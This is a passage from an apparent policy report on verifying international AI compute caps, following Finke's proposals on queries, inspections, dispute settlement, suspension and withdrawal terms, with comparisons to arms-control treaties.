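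In the earlier accounting example, a state with 50,000 chips had about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations that its registered training did not explain. The verifier would start with a private query giving the figure, the period and the evidence. Once it received the query, the state would have to stop deleting logs and saved snapshots, because otherwise it could destroy them before its reply was due. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to answer a request to clarify its conduct.

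The state might reply that the chips were serving users, and correct its declaration. The correction should have to include evidence that inspectors can check, such as serving logs from weeks the verifier picks. The registry would keep the old figure beside the new one, with both dates. A state that promptly corrects an honest mistake should face no penalty, because a penalty would give it a reason to defend the wrong number. But if a state made corrections only after queries, and each correction exactly closed the gap, the verifier would have grounds to look more closely.

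If the gap remained, inspectors would visit to count the chips and measure their utilisation. The agreement has to say who can stop such a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so a state's allies cannot block the inspection by delaying the decision. A two-party exchange has no council to filter out frivolous demands, so it would need to limit the number of inspections each side can demand.

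The two sides may then agree on the facts but not on what they mean. For example, they might disagree about whether repeated calculations count towards the total, a question that engineers from both sides could settle. If the state had broken a rule, diplomats would have to discuss whether it did so deliberately and how it would correct the violation. Without a procedure like this, accusations can continue for decades. Finke notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, while Russia accuses the United States.

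Suspension should come only when these steps have failed or confirmed a serious breach. Members could first suspend the registration of the model concerned, then deny the state access to other members' entries. The state should still have to report to the registry, because otherwise the penalty would free it from scrutiny. Members might act before the inquiry ends only if inspectors had strong evidence that a forbidden run was still in progress. In that case, they could require the state to halt the run, and let it resume if the inquiry found no breach.

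Tougher penalties may be unavailable against the strongest states. Finke expects violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Some researchers have proposed that members jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt another's development by withholding its key. Finke does not assume that anyone will build this, and without it he thinks great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A false public accusation would therefore harm an honest state and make the next accusation easier to dismiss.

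### What withdrawal would leave behind

A state may leave because others have caught it cheating, or because it no longer thinks the agreement protects it. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties that Finke studied sets criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can lapse. They mainly specify how an individual member may leave, and several arms treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" threaten the member's supreme interests.

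Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that caps training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

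Finke bases the four-month notice period on the danger that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to train at the cap and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. About 72% of 86 international agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods.

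A short notice period helps the state that wants to leave, but gives the others less time to react. A state with a million of the chips in the accounting example could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days, so it could exceed a cap of that size within a week of its notice expiring. Members with similar numbers of chips could respond just as fast, but a member that first had to build a data centre would need all four months, even at record speed.

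The fixed term creates a similar problem for everyone at once. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing for rapid development. A register of chips, which would record the purchases, might reveal these preparations, but a register of models would show nothing until training began.

After a state left the agreement, some of its old registry entries would stay useful longer than others. Its chip count would be out of date as soon as it bought more chips. Its model fingerprints could still be used years later to identify copies of those models, wherever they appeared. But if an unlisted model turned up, the fingerprints could not show whether the state had trained it lawfully after leaving or had hidden it while still a member.

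An agreement could require a state to answer open queries before its withdrawal took effect. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly bars a state from leaving while it is in an armed conflict. Such a clause would at least make it clear that a state was leaving to escape an inquiry, but it could not force the state to let inspectors in. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and others still do not accept that it has left, but that does not give inspectors access to its reactors.

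The departing state would also keep whatever it had learned about the others. In a two-party exchange, this could include every figure its rival had ever declared, and nobody could confirm that it had deleted its copies. An agency that shared only its conclusions would leave the state with much less information. However, the agency's inspectors would lose access to the records that developers keep on their premises. Members could protect some of that evidence by depositing encrypted copies in a neutral country while they were still on good terms, with the key divided so that neither the agency nor the owner could open them alone.
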